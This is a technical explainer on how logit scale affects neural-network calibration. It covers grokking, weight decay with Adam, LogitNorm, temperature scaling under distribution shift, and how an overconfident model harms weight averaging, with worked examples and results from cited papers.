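The CIFAR-10 network was still improving as its weights grew. In some small experiments on grokking, though, each update near the output mostly increases the scale of the logits. Grokking is when a network first memorises its training set and only much later starts to get unseen cases right. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied it mainly on addition modulo 113, where a network trains on some of the possible sums and has to work out the rest.

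They define "naïve loss minimization" as any change to the parameters that lowers the training loss by multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1. In a network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by λ > 1 has this effect, because it multiplies the logits by λ^L, the many-layer version of the λ² rule. In networks with biases, multiplying only the final layer is usually enough.

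Once the networks reached 100% training accuracy, their updates aligned with this direction. Prieto and colleagues measured the alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It rose to 0.9 in the output layers. Networks with bias terms behaved similarly.

Prieto and colleagues tested whether the scaling caused the delay by changing the optimiser to discard the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. A small transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first memorising the training set. Ordinary training without regularisation usually made no progress on unseen cases. Removing the scaling component removed the delay, which is better evidence than the alignment alone.

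The growing logits hindered learning partly through rounding. Computing the softmax involves adding the exponentials of the logit gaps to 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. The loss on that example then becomes exactly zero, the gradient for the true class disappears, and learning stops. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, the networks generalised without regularisation, even though their weights grew substantially. This suggests that large weights alone did not prevent generalisation.

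These problems are small enough for a network to memorise completely, so the 0.9 figure shouldn't be applied to an image classifier that still makes training mistakes. The comparison with squared error still applies to such a classifier. Squared error gives each logit a fixed target, and the loss rises if the logit overshoots it. Cross-entropy has no such target, so the scale can keep rising.

### How far weight decay limits the growth

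Most training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so might be expected to keep confidence reasonable. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) repaired the rounding problem, then worked out where the logits stop growing when weight decay is combined with Adam.

Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a gradient that has become a thousand times smaller still produces a step of about the same length, and the logits keep growing at nearly full speed. Adam also adds a small constant, ε, to the divisor. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the steps shrink along with them, and weight decay can balance the steps. Since the gradients fall exponentially with the margin (the true class's lead over all its rivals combined), this balance occurs at a margin of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

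With Adam's default ε of 10⁻⁸, that margin is 18.4, which gives a confidence of about 0.99999999 on the training examples. Experiments on addition modulo 31 matched the formula for a wide range of ε, and without weight decay the margins rose above the predicted value. Weight decay therefore stops the growth on memorised data, but the level where it stops does not depend on the network's accuracy on new data. Stronger weight decay would matter more on a task with noisy labels, where mistakes in the training set also limit the scale of the logits.

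Barron and colleagues also found that logit growth can eventually reduce accuracy. On a harder arithmetic task without weight decay, the usual softmax code reached the rounding limit and test accuracy dropped from 61% to 23%. With the repaired code, it rose to 85%. Logit growth during training can affect what a network learns next, even though scaling up a finished network's logits can't change its answers.

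### Measuring the size of the logits

The logits of image classifiers also grow during training. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average norm of its logits (the square root of the sum of their squares). They did this for CIFAR-10 pictures and for photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The average norm rose for both sets, reaching 12.80 for the CIFAR-10 pictures and 10.91 for the house numbers by the end of training, so the network gave large logits even to pictures outside its classes.

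The proposed remedy, LogitNorm, divides each picture's logits by their norm and by a fixed constant before computing the training loss. Making the logits longer then has no effect on the loss, so the network can lower the loss only by changing their direction. The average norms fell to 1.48 for the familiar pictures and 0.49 for the house numbers. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.75% to 94.69%.

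The two kinds of picture also became easier to tell apart. Wei and colleagues set a confidence threshold that 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures pass. With ordinary training, 50.33% of the house numbers also passed, compared with 8.03% with LogitNorm. Making the norm small wasn't enough. When they added a penalty on the norm to the ordinary loss, the averages fell to 1.90 and 1.74, but the share of unfamiliar pictures that passed, across six sets, rose from 49.52% to 57.62%. The separation came from the difference in norm between familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

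However, LogitNorm's raw probabilities are badly calibrated. Its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 66.95%, compared with 3.20% for ordinary training. The model was underconfident, the opposite of the usual error. Its accuracy was near 95%, so its average confidence must have been about 28%. Ten logits with a norm of 1.48 can't produce a confidence above 0.35. After temperature scaling, LogitNorm had the lower ECE, at 0.41% against 0.66%, so anyone who uses its probabilities has to fit a temperature.

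### Norm or range?

The norm has a weakness as a measure of confidence, because adding a constant to every logit changes it without changing any probability. Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, therefore blame the range, which is the largest logit minus the smallest. Three logit vectors show the difference:

| Logits | Norm | Range | Confidence |
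|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.576 |
| 12, 11, 11 | 19.6 | 1 | 0.576 |
| 10, 5, 5 | 12.2 | 5 | 0.987 |

The second vector has the largest norm but the same confidence as the first. The third has a smaller norm and a much higher confidence.

Murugesan and colleagues found this problem in CLIP, whose logits are similarity scores between a picture and a caption for each class. They adapted CLIP to ImageNet with 16 labelled pictures per class and tested it on four variants of ImageNet. One method, CoOp, keeps the network fixed and learns a better wording for the captions. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, it raised average accuracy from 40.62% to 40.86% and ECE from 7.18% to 10.97%. Across the methods they examined, the norm of the logits fell and their range rose as calibration got worse.

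They then rescaled each picture's adapted logits to have the same range as the original CLIP's logits for that picture. This keeps the order of the classes, so accuracy stayed the same, and CoOp's ECE fell to 7.82%. The norm typically increased as calibration improved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the norm caused the miscalibration. Shrinking the range to half of the original raised ECE to 24.44%, and shrinking it to a quarter raised it to 37.72%. The original CLIP happened to have a reasonable range, and smaller ranges made the model underconfident.

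The two papers mostly agree about the mechanism, although Murugesan and colleagues present this as a refutation of the norm account. Multiplying the logits by β multiplies both the norm and the range by β. The two measures behave differently only when the logits also share a constant offset. That matters more for CLIP, probably because its similarity scores can all be well above zero from the start. In a new final layer, the derivatives with respect to the logits always add up to zero, as −0.424, 0.212 and 0.212 do in the dog example, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the class weights. The logits therefore pick up little shared offset, and the norm is a fair measure of their spread.

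The range doesn't fully determine confidence either, because confidence depends on the gaps between the top logit and all the others, and the range is only the largest of these gaps. For example, the logits 5, 0, 0 and 5, 5, 0 both have a range of 5, but their confidences are 0.987 and 0.498.

Adaptation can raise the scale even without labels. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts CLIP's caption wording for each new picture to lower the entropy of the prediction. A larger β lowers entropy whether or not the prediction is right, so this objective has no optimal β like the 3.462 in the first table. Over 11 datasets, Murugesan and colleagues found that the method raised average accuracy from 56.03% to 58.03% and average ECE from 5.04% to 11.27%.

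### Is overfitting the whole explanation?

Mattei and Loureiro point out an apparent paradox. Training and temperature fitting minimise the same loss, so a trained network should already have the best scale. The usual explanation is that the network has overfitted. It has more parameters than it needs and has memorised the training set, so its scale suits those examples. The CIFAR-10 and grokking results fit this explanation well.

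Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied logistic regression, which is the two-class version of a final layer with no network in front of it. The labels came from a logistic model, so the classifier had exactly the right form, and there were far more examples than parameters. They proved that when the number of features $d$ and the number of examples $n$ are both large, the fitted classifier is still overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$.

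Their formula shows where the excess comes from. When the classifier gives a probability $p$, the true rate is the average over a standard normal variable $Z$ of

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert w_\star\rVert \cos\theta}{\lVert \hat w\rVert}\,\sigma^{-1}(p) + \lVert w_\star\rVert \sin\theta\, Z\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability, $\sigma^{-1}(p)$ is the classifier's logit, $w_\star$ and $\hat w$ are the true and fitted weights, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Suppose the true weights have length 1, and the fitted ones have length 1.1 and point about 18 degrees off. The fraction in front of the logit is then 0.95 / 1.1 = 0.86, so the fitted logits are too large by a factor of about 1.16. This happens because the classifier has fitted some of the noise in its sample. At a stated probability of 0.90, the true rate is about 0.866, and nearly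 all of the shortfall comes from that fraction.

In simulations with 100 features, the overconfidence appeared at every sample size from 400 to 10,000 and was worse for smaller samples. Bai and colleagues also found overconfidence in logistic regression on five CIFAR-10 classes, with 25,000 images and 3,072 features. But overconfidence isn't universal, because they constructed an unusual replacement for the logistic function that produces slight underconfidence for predicted probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

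This shows that a model can be overconfident without having more parameters than examples. The cause is still overfitting in the broader sense, because the excess confidence comes from fitting a limited sample and shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. Having many parameters makes the problem worse, and if they let the model separate the training data, no finite logit scale minimizes the training loss.

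Training data can be separable even when its labels are very noisy. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analyses data so noisy that even a classifier with the true weights would be wrong 35% of the time. With fewer than about 2.4 examples per feature, some set of weights still classified every training example correctly, and without regularisation the weights grew without limit. Nearly every prediction then has a probability close to 0 or 1. The few predictions with a probability of 0.75 lie almost on the decision boundary and are right only half the time.

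Clarté and colleagues regularised their model with a penalty on the squared length of the weights. As they strengthened the penalty, overconfidence shrank and then turned into underconfidence. A model with the same data and the same number of parameters can therefore be overconfident or underconfident, depending on the penalty. Mattei and Loureiro cite this line of work as evidence that calibration doesn't simply get worse as parameters are added.

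Clarté and colleagues also chose the penalty strength on validation data in two ways, by lowest error rate and by lowest log loss. The two choices gave almost the same test error. In most settings the model chosen by log loss was clearly less overconfident, but with many examples and noisy labels it was more overconfident.

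## Why does a scale that suits familiar data fail under distribution shift?

Fitting a temperature on held-out data removes the excess scale from training, but only for data like the held-out examples. The fitted temperature reflects how often a logit gap of a given size went with a correct answer on those examples. Suppose a two-class model was right on 95% of the held-out photographs where its gap was 3, and the fitted temperature turns that gap into a confidence of 0.95. On foggy photographs with the same gap, the model might be right only 68% of the time, but its confidence would still be 0.95 because the softmax depends only on the logits.

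### One cue, more noise

Suppose a model has to tell class A from class B using a single number, x. In class A, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 1, and in class B it follows one centred on −1. Both curves have standard deviation s, and the classes are equally common. The log-odds of A, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by B's, come from the heights of the two curves at x:

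$$\log\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2x}{s^2}$$

In a two-class softmax, the model's log-odds equal the difference between its two logits. Suppose a model learned the task at s = 1, where the true log-odds are 2x, and its logits differ by exactly 2x. It is perfectly calibrated there, so its best temperature is 1. At x = 1.5, for example, its logits differ by 3, its confidence is 0.953, and 95.3% of the inputs with that x are in class A.

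If the sensor that measures x becomes noisier and s rises to 2, the model still computes 2x, but the true log-odds are only 0.5x. At x = 1.5 its confidence is 0.953, while the true probability of A is 0.679. Dividing every logit by 4 corrects the model's confidence at every x, because 2x / 4 = 0.5x. The table shows three other shifts for the same model.

| Data | True log-odds | Accuracy | Average confidence | Best temperature |
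|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: centres ±1, s = 1 | 2x | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1 |
| More noise: s = 2 | 0.5x | 0.691 | 0.885 | 4 |
| Weaker cue: centres ±0.25, s = 1 | 0.5x | 0.599 | 0.783 | 4 |
| Less noise: s = 0.5 | 8x | 0.977 | 0.849 | 0.25 |
| Reversed cue: centres swapped, s = 1 | −2x | 0.159 | 0.841 | none |

With more noise, x tends to land further from zero, so the average logit gap grows from 2.3 to 3.6. This raises average confidence even though accuracy falls by 15 points, so someone tracking only average confidence would think the model had improved. With a weaker cue, average confidence falls, but by much less than accuracy, and the best temperature is again 4.

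### When no temperature can help

In the last row, the centres of the two classes have changed places. At x = 1.5 the model still picks A with a confidence of 0.953, but only 4.7% of those inputs are in class A. Multiplying the logits by −1 would correct them. A positive β keeps the model picking the wrong class, and confidence in a two-class model can't go below 0.5. Raising the temperature without limit therefore only lowers the average confidence toward 0.5, which is 0.341 above the accuracy.

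Cues reverse in practice when they are only side effects of how people collected the data, like the water behind a sea turtle. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of marks that technicians put on X-rays, which can go with illness in one hospital and with health in another. A classifier that gives these marks any weight can have an arbitrarily high loss in a new hospital, because the correlation there can be both reversed and stronger.

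Checking calibration in several settings can reveal this problem, which a check in a single setting can't. In the noise example, a calibrated model needs a gap of 2x at s = 1 and 0.5x at s = 2, so the only logistic model calibrated in both settings ignores x and always answers 0.5. Wald and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers with normally distributed features. If the classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many settings as it has unstable cues, and the settings differ enough, it must give every unstable cue a weight of zero. The theorem is hard to apply to a deep network because nobody knows how many of its features are unstable.

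Temperature scaling also fails when the class proportions change. If class A makes up 10% of the inputs instead of half, the true log-odds become 2x − 2.2. At x = 0 the probability of A is 0.1, but the model gives 0.5 at every temperature, because the logit gap is zero and dividing it by any temperature leaves it at zero. Correcting this requires subtracting 2.2 from the gap, which changes the predicted class for every x between 0 and 1.1.

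### The effective slope

The first four rows of the table all follow one formula. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, supposes that the logit gap is normally distributed with mean m for one class and −m for the other, and with the same variance v for both. When the gap is t, the model's confidence is σ(t), where σ is the logistic function, but the probability that its answer is correct is

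$$P(\text{correct}\mid t) = \sigma(\kappa t), \qquad \kappa = \frac{2m}{v}$$

The effective slope κ is below 1 when the model is overconfident and above 1 when it is underconfident, and the best temperature is 1/κ. In the noisy example the gap is 2x, so its mean is 2 and its variance is 16. This gives κ = 4/16 = 0.25 and a temperature of 4. For the reversed cue the mean is −2 and κ is −1, and no positive temperature can match a negative slope.

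Bahi's subject is graph neural networks, which classify the points of a network (papers linked by citations, for example) by combining each point's features with its neighbours'. Their accuracy depends on homophily, the share of links that join two points of the same class. If the homophily is h, a share h of the neighbours pulls a point's average towards the right class and a share 1 − h pulls it towards the wrong one, so the useful signal is proportional to 2h − 1. For a model calibrated on a source graph with homophily $h_s$ and then used on a target graph with homophily $h_t$, the slope is

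$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\bigr)}{(2h_s-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\bigr)}$$

where ρ measures how strong the class signal in the features is compared with the noise. With a source homophily of 0.8 and ρ = 1, the formula gives the following values.

| Target homophily | Effective slope | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 1.68 |
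| 0.6 | 0.28 | 3.59 |
| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.4 | −0.28 | none |

At a homophily of 0.5, a neighbour is as likely to be from the other class as from the same one, so the logits carry no information about the class. Below 0.5, averaging over neighbours favours the wrong class, as in the reversed cue.

On simulated graphs, the predicted temperature had a 0.99 correlation with the best temperature measured from the target labels, with an average error of 0.11. Bahi's proof assumes equally common classes, normally distributed features, many neighbours per point, and a linear classifier whose weights already point in the best direction. It also assumes that every point undergoes the same shift. The simulated graphs follow the same statistical model as the proof, so the high correlation mostly confirms the algebra and that about 20 neighbours are enough for it to hold.

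The evidence from real data is about a weaker claim, that one temperature is enough. Bahi added noise to the features of five real graphs, which had ECEs of up to 0.145 before correction. Fitting a temperature to labels from the shifted graph itself reduced the ECE to between 0.007 and 0.024 on all five. The usual method, fitting the temperature on source data, helped on four graphs but raised the fifth's ECE from 0.145 to 0.206. Users who have to act on predictions for new data rarely have the labels needed for the better fit.

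A single temperature is also not enough when the shift affects some inputs more than others. Suppose half the inputs to the two-class model come from the old sensor (s = 1) and half from the noisy one (s = 2). Among inputs at x = 1.5, class A is right 83.4% of the time, and a temperature of 1.86 gives the model that confidence. The model is then underconfident on inputs from the old sensor, where A is right 95.3% of the time, and overconfident on inputs from the noisy one, where A is right 67.9% of the time. ECE measured on the pooled data would show no error at that confidence level.

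Medical statisticians call the same slope the calibration slope and estimate it with Cox's method, which finds the β that best fits the outcomes. In *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024) tested four published models of COVID-19 patients' outcomes on 11,338 hospital patients in nine low- and middle-income countries. The slopes were 0.37, 0.55, 0.79 and 0.85, which correspond to best temperatures between 1.2 and 2.7.

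Some of the excess confidence was probably there before anyone moved the models to another country. Their developers had little data (one model was based on 19 deaths among 296 patients), and Damen and colleagues describe the low slopes as consistent with overfitting. In addition, 4.36 times as many patients died as the model with a slope of 0.79 had predicted. This error, like the change in class frequencies above, calls for an added constant, so a temperature could correct at most part of it.

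### Temperature scaling on corrupted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) showed in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that good calibration on familiar data doesn't carry over to shifted data. They compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on deliberately damaged data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths. For Criteo, a dataset of 37 million online adverts used to predict clicks, they replaced a growing share of the category labels with random ones. They fitted the temperature on undamaged validation data.

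The table gives the ECE over all the damaged versions of each dataset. The upper quartile is the value that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Dataset | Median, uncorrected | Median, temperature scaling | Upper quartile, uncorrected | Upper quartile, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.164 | 0.129 |
| Criteo | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.149 |

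On the images, temperature scaling still helped, but the calibration error grew steadily with the strength of the corruption, as the effective slope would lead one to expect. The networks were already overconfident before the shift, so the fitted temperature correctly lowered their confidence, but the shifted data needed a higher temperature still. On Criteo, temperature scaling worsened both calibration and the Brier score. A validation temperature below 1 would explain this, because it would have raised the model's confidence just before the data became less informative.

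Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that temperature scaling gave almost no benefit on satellite and aerial images with artificial clouds. They took 16 pretrained image networks, kept their parameters fixed, and trained a linear classifier on the features of each for four sets of images. They fitted each temperature on 400 clean images and then added the clouds. At the third of five cloud strengths, average accuracy had fallen from 0.84 to 0.34, and temperature scaling slightly raised the average ECE. It rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on everyday photographs.

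Temperature scaling had little to correct on the clean images, where the ECE was only 0.034 for the satellite group and 0.038 for the other. The averages also combine networks whose ECE rose with networks whose ECE fell. Swin-Tiny, a network pretrained on everyday photographs, had the lowest uncorrected ECE under these clouds, at 0.09, and temperature scaling raised it by 0.069. For Prithvi-v2-300, a satellite network, temperature scaling lowered the ECE by 0.066, from 0.59 to about 0.52, so confidence still exceeded accuracy by more than half.

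Lehmann and colleagues also looked for the reason in the features. They compared each network's features for clean and corrupted versions of the same pictures, using a similarity measure that is 1 when the overall arrangement of the pictures stays the same. The satellite networks averaged 0.82 and the others 0.61, so the satellite networks' features changed less, even though their accuracy fell about as much. If the features hardly change, the logits hardly change either, and confidence stays high while predictions become wrong. About 14% of the satellite networks' predictions were confident mistakes on pictures whose features had changed more than usual, compared with 6% for the others.

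This explanation rests on correlations across a small number of networks, which also differ in architecture and size. One satellite network, Panopticon, was the least prone to these confident mistakes even though its features were stable (0.79). The study also used artificial clouds and did not fine-tune the networks. But the temperature fitted on clean data fails whether or not this explanation is right, and it fails for the general-purpose networks too.

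### When shift leaves a model underconfident

A shift produces underconfidence when it makes the cue more reliable than it was on the calibration data. In the first table, halving the noise raises accuracy to 0.977 while average confidence barely changes, and the best temperature falls to 0.25. In Bahi's formula, the same happens when the new graph has higher homophily than the old one. For two of the COVID-19 models, the range of slopes that Damen and colleagues expect in a new country also extends above 1, to 1.25 and 1.22.

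Most shifts that researchers test make the task harder, so a model that is underconfident on them was usually underconfident before the shift. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this underconfidence on familiar data in newer image networks. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, classified 86.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer had lower accuracy, 81.8%, but a better ECE, 0.038.

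Shift brings an underconfident model closer to calibration, because its accuracy falls towards its confidence. On ImageNet-V2 the ECE of the three newer networks fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the ECE of the three older ones rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe corruption. The lower ECE is partly luck, because the original underconfidence happens to offset the fall in accuracy, and the model makes more mistakes than it did before the shift.

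For newer networks such as ConvNeXt and EVA, a temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet is below 1 and raises their confidence. This improves calibration on familiar images, where it reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, but it removes the underconfidence that had limited their calibration error under shift. Compared with no correction, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. It also raised EVA's ECE on ImageNet-V2, a mild shift.

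The underconfidence seems to come more from training than from the networks' design. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT (the third newer network) on pictures of skin lesions and then corrupted the test pictures, the ECE rose with the error rate, as it does for older models. They suggest that pretraining on large amounts of similar data caused the pattern on ImageNet, but they did not vary the parts of training separately.

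### Shifts that leave calibration alone

Some shifts do not harm calibration. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) work out when covariate shift leaves calibration intact. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each class given the input stays the same. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.7 to two kinds of patient, younger ones whose true risk is 0.6 and older ones whose true risk is 0.8. In a hospital with equal numbers of each, 70% fall ill and the model is calibrated. In a hospital where 80% are older, 76% fall ill and the model is underconfident. Where 80% are younger, 64% fall ill and the model is overconfident.

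The theorem says that calibration carries over exactly when, at every confidence level, the average true probability among the inputs that receive that confidence is the same before and after the shift. The hospital could therefore admit many more patients at high risk and few at low risk without any harm, provided the mix within each level stayed the same. In Dong and colleagues' own example, the inputs move from being centred on −0.5 to being centred on 0.5. The model gives x and −x the same confidence, and their true probabilities are also the same, so the calibration error doesn't change. (The model in the example was miscalibrated before the shift and stays equally miscalibrated after it.)

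Fog on a photograph can count as covariate shift because it doesn't change which animal is in the picture, but it still breaks calibration. Photographs that get a confidence of 0.95 now include many in which the fog hides the features that usually identify the animal, so the average true probability at that level drops. In the two-class example, if x stands for a feature that a network extracts from a photograph, the fog corresponds to extra noise in x. The label depends on the photograph as before, but x predicts it less reliably, and the final layer receives only x.

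### The same inputs, different labels

The best temperature can also change when the inputs stay the same but the standard for a correct answer changes. Suppose 100 people label each picture in a blurry set, and for every picture 70 choose "dog" and 30 choose "wolf". If the dataset keeps only the majority vote, every label is "dog". A network that always answers "dog" is then always right, so its fitted temperature heads towards zero and its confidence towards 1. If the dataset keeps all the votes instead, the best confidence is 0.7.

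Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much this matters by fitting one temperature on majority-vote labels and another on the full spread of human answers. The pictures came from CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each test picture in CIFAR-10. The language data came from ChaosNLI, a set of ambiguous sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah fitted both temperatures for three sizes of network on the pictures and on each of two groups of sentence pairs.

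The temperature fitted to the human answers was higher than the one fitted to the majority vote in all nine cases, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. Using the majority-vote temperature worsened the Brier score against the human answers by 0.002 to 0.003 for the pictures and by 0.045 to 0.134 for the sentence pairs. This worsening grew with network size on the pictures and on one group of sentence pairs, but shrank on the other group, which Dogah attributes to accuracy near chance. However, guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, and these networks were right 50% to 53% of the time, so the reversal may be real.

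The language figures probably overstate the effect of the labels. Dogah fitted the majority-vote temperature on separate validation examples and the other temperature on ChaosNLI, whose sentence pairs are unusually ambiguous, so the two temperatures differ partly because the inputs differ. The image comparison isolates the effect of the labels better, because CIFAR-10H only adds new labels to the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. There, the higher temperature was 1.26 to 1.32 times the majority-vote temperature.

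## What happens when an overconfident fine-tuned model is averaged with another model's weights?

When a model is used alone, the wrong logit scale makes its confidence inaccurate but doesn't change the class it predicts. When its weights are averaged with another model's, the merged model's logits combine contributions from both, and a model whose logits are too large contributes too much. This can change the predicted class and lower accuracy.

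### Averaging a model with its own earlier version

Wortsman and colleagues average a model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning, usually half and half, a method they call WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). The table shows the accuracy (in percent) of a large CLIP model when fine-tuning changed the whole network. The five shifted sets are the four ImageNet variants described earlier and ObjectNet.

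| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted sets, average | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 76.6 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

Fine-tuning gained almost 10 points on ImageNet and lost almost 5 on the shifted sets. The merged model beat both of the models it was made from on both measures. A simple compromise between the two would have scored about 81 on ImageNet and 71 on the shifted sets.

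The method also worked on other kinds of shift, such as satellite images from new places and wildlife photographs from new cameras. Across six such shifts, the merged model beat the fine-tuned one by 1.7 to 23.2 points, and it never lost more than 0.3 points on familiar data. Adding the pre-trained model helped even on the satellite and wildlife images, where that model was less than 30% accurate by itself.

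Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP with two learning rates, one ten times the other. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift, so ImageNet accuracy showed almost none of the difference. Averaging with the pre-trained model can remove this trade-off.

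### How two wrong answers can average to a right one

Lin and colleagues found that the merged model was often right on pictures that both of its parents got wrong, especially in the shifted test sets. The reverse, with both parents right and the merged model wrong, was much less common, at only about 0.5% of each test set.

Their explanation is that the parents rely on different cues. Suppose that in the training pictures, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses the shape and the fur. For a brown dog on grass, they give these logits:

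| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but about different classes. The shape adds 0.4 to dog's score in both models, so averaging keeps all of it. Averaging also halves each model's mistake, so the averaged model predicts dog.

This only works if the two models' logits have similar scales. If the fur model's logits are five times as large (2, 0 and 3), the averages become 1.2 for dog, 0.3 for cow and 1.5 for camel, and the merged model predicts camel. In this example, any factor above 2 brings the mistake back. The fur model predicts camel on its own at every scale, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

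Lin and colleagues tested the idea of diverse cues on images of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches. In the training images, the colour of every patch reveals the digit. In the test images, each patch takes a random colour with probability p. At p = 0.8, two networks trained from different random starting weights scored 48.6% and 49.3%, and the average of their outputs scored 55.3%. In a separate run, one network scored 49.3% and sixteen together scored 64.9%.

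When all 32 patches in an image had the same colour, so that there was only one unreliable cue to learn, sixteen networks with averaged outputs scored 27.8%, no better than a single network at 27.9%. This is good evidence that the gain comes from the variety of cues, though the experiment didn't average weights. Weight averaging needs a shared pre-trained starting point, which these small networks didn't have.

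Lin and colleagues suggest that the gain from adding more networks may help explain why model soups work. A model soup averages the weights of several versions of one pre-trained model, each fine-tuned with different settings. If the same explanation applies to soups, averaging should be harmed in the same way when one of the models has a much larger scale than the others.

### Counting the cues

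Lin and colleagues also give a small model in which the harm from a scale mismatch can be calculated exactly. There are three classes, and each cue adds 1 to the logit of the class it points to. Reliable cues always point to the true class. Unreliable cues did so in training, but after the shift each one has a probability p of pointing to a class drawn at random from the three. It therefore points to each wrong class with probability p/3 and to the true class with probability 1 − 2p/3. At p = 0.9, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4.

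Models A and B each use two reliable and three unreliable cues, with no cue in common. For a picture of a dog, model A's dog logit is always at least 2. It can go wrong in two ways at p = 0.9:

- All three unreliable cues point to the same wrong class, which wins by 3 to 2. The probability is 2 × 0.3³ = 0.054.
- Two unreliable cues point to one wrong class and the third points to the other, so dog ties with a wrong class at 2. The probability is 6 × 0.3³ = 0.162. A little random noise breaks the tie, and half of these cases go wrong.

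The accuracy is therefore 1 − 0.054 − 0.081 = 0.865, and the same steps for any p give 1 − 5p³/27. (The main text of the paper prints 1 − p³/9, which would be 0.919, but the proof in its appendix and a simulation both agree with 0.865.)

The balanced average of A and B has four reliable cues and six unreliable ones. A wrong class now needs at least four of the six unreliable cues even to tie. The accuracy is

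$$1 - \frac{2p^5}{81} - \frac{17p^6}{729}$$

which is 0.973 at p = 0.9. Averaging has removed four fifths of the errors.

Suppose model A is overconfident, with its final weights and features both multiplied by λ. The merged model multiplies the averaged weights by the averaged features. Since the two models use different cues, multiplying one model's weights by the other's features gives zero. This leaves only the product of each model's weights with its own features, so by the λ² rule A's original logits count λ² times as much as B's.

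When A is wrong outright, its dog logit is 1 below the winner's, and in the merged model this deficit becomes λ². Model B can make up for it only if its own dog logit leads that class by more than λ². B's largest possible lead is 5, which happens when its two reliable and three unreliable cues all point to dog. Once λ² is above 5, B can never correct one of A's outright mistakes, and the accuracy falls to

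$$1 - \frac{2p^3}{27} - \frac{5p^6}{243}$$

or 0.935 at p = 0.9. The error rate has gone from 2.7% to 6.5%.

The loss builds up gradually below that point. All of B's possible leads are whole numbers, so the accuracy changes in steps:

| λ² | Share of A's outright mistakes that B corrects | Accuracy of the merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 70% | 0.973 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 46% | 0.960 |
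| Between 3 and 4 | 21% | 0.946 |
| Between 4 and 5 | 6% | 0.939 |
| Above 5 | 0% | 0.935 |

Even with a very large λ, the merged model does better than A alone, because B still decides the 16% of cases where A has a tie. Exact ties are an artefact of counting whole cues, and real networks almost never have them, so with a large enough λ, a real merged model would probably be little better than its overconfident parent.

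Averaging also changes the scale of the merged model's logits. On familiar data, where every cue is right, A and B each have logits of 5, 0 and 0 and a confidence of 0.987. Their balanced weight average has logits of 2.5, 0 and 0 and a confidence of 0.859, because averaging halves both the weights and the features of each model. With λ² = 5, the top logit is 7.5 and the confidence is 0.999. Averaging models that share most of their parameters would not halve the logits, but a merged model still needs its own calibration check.

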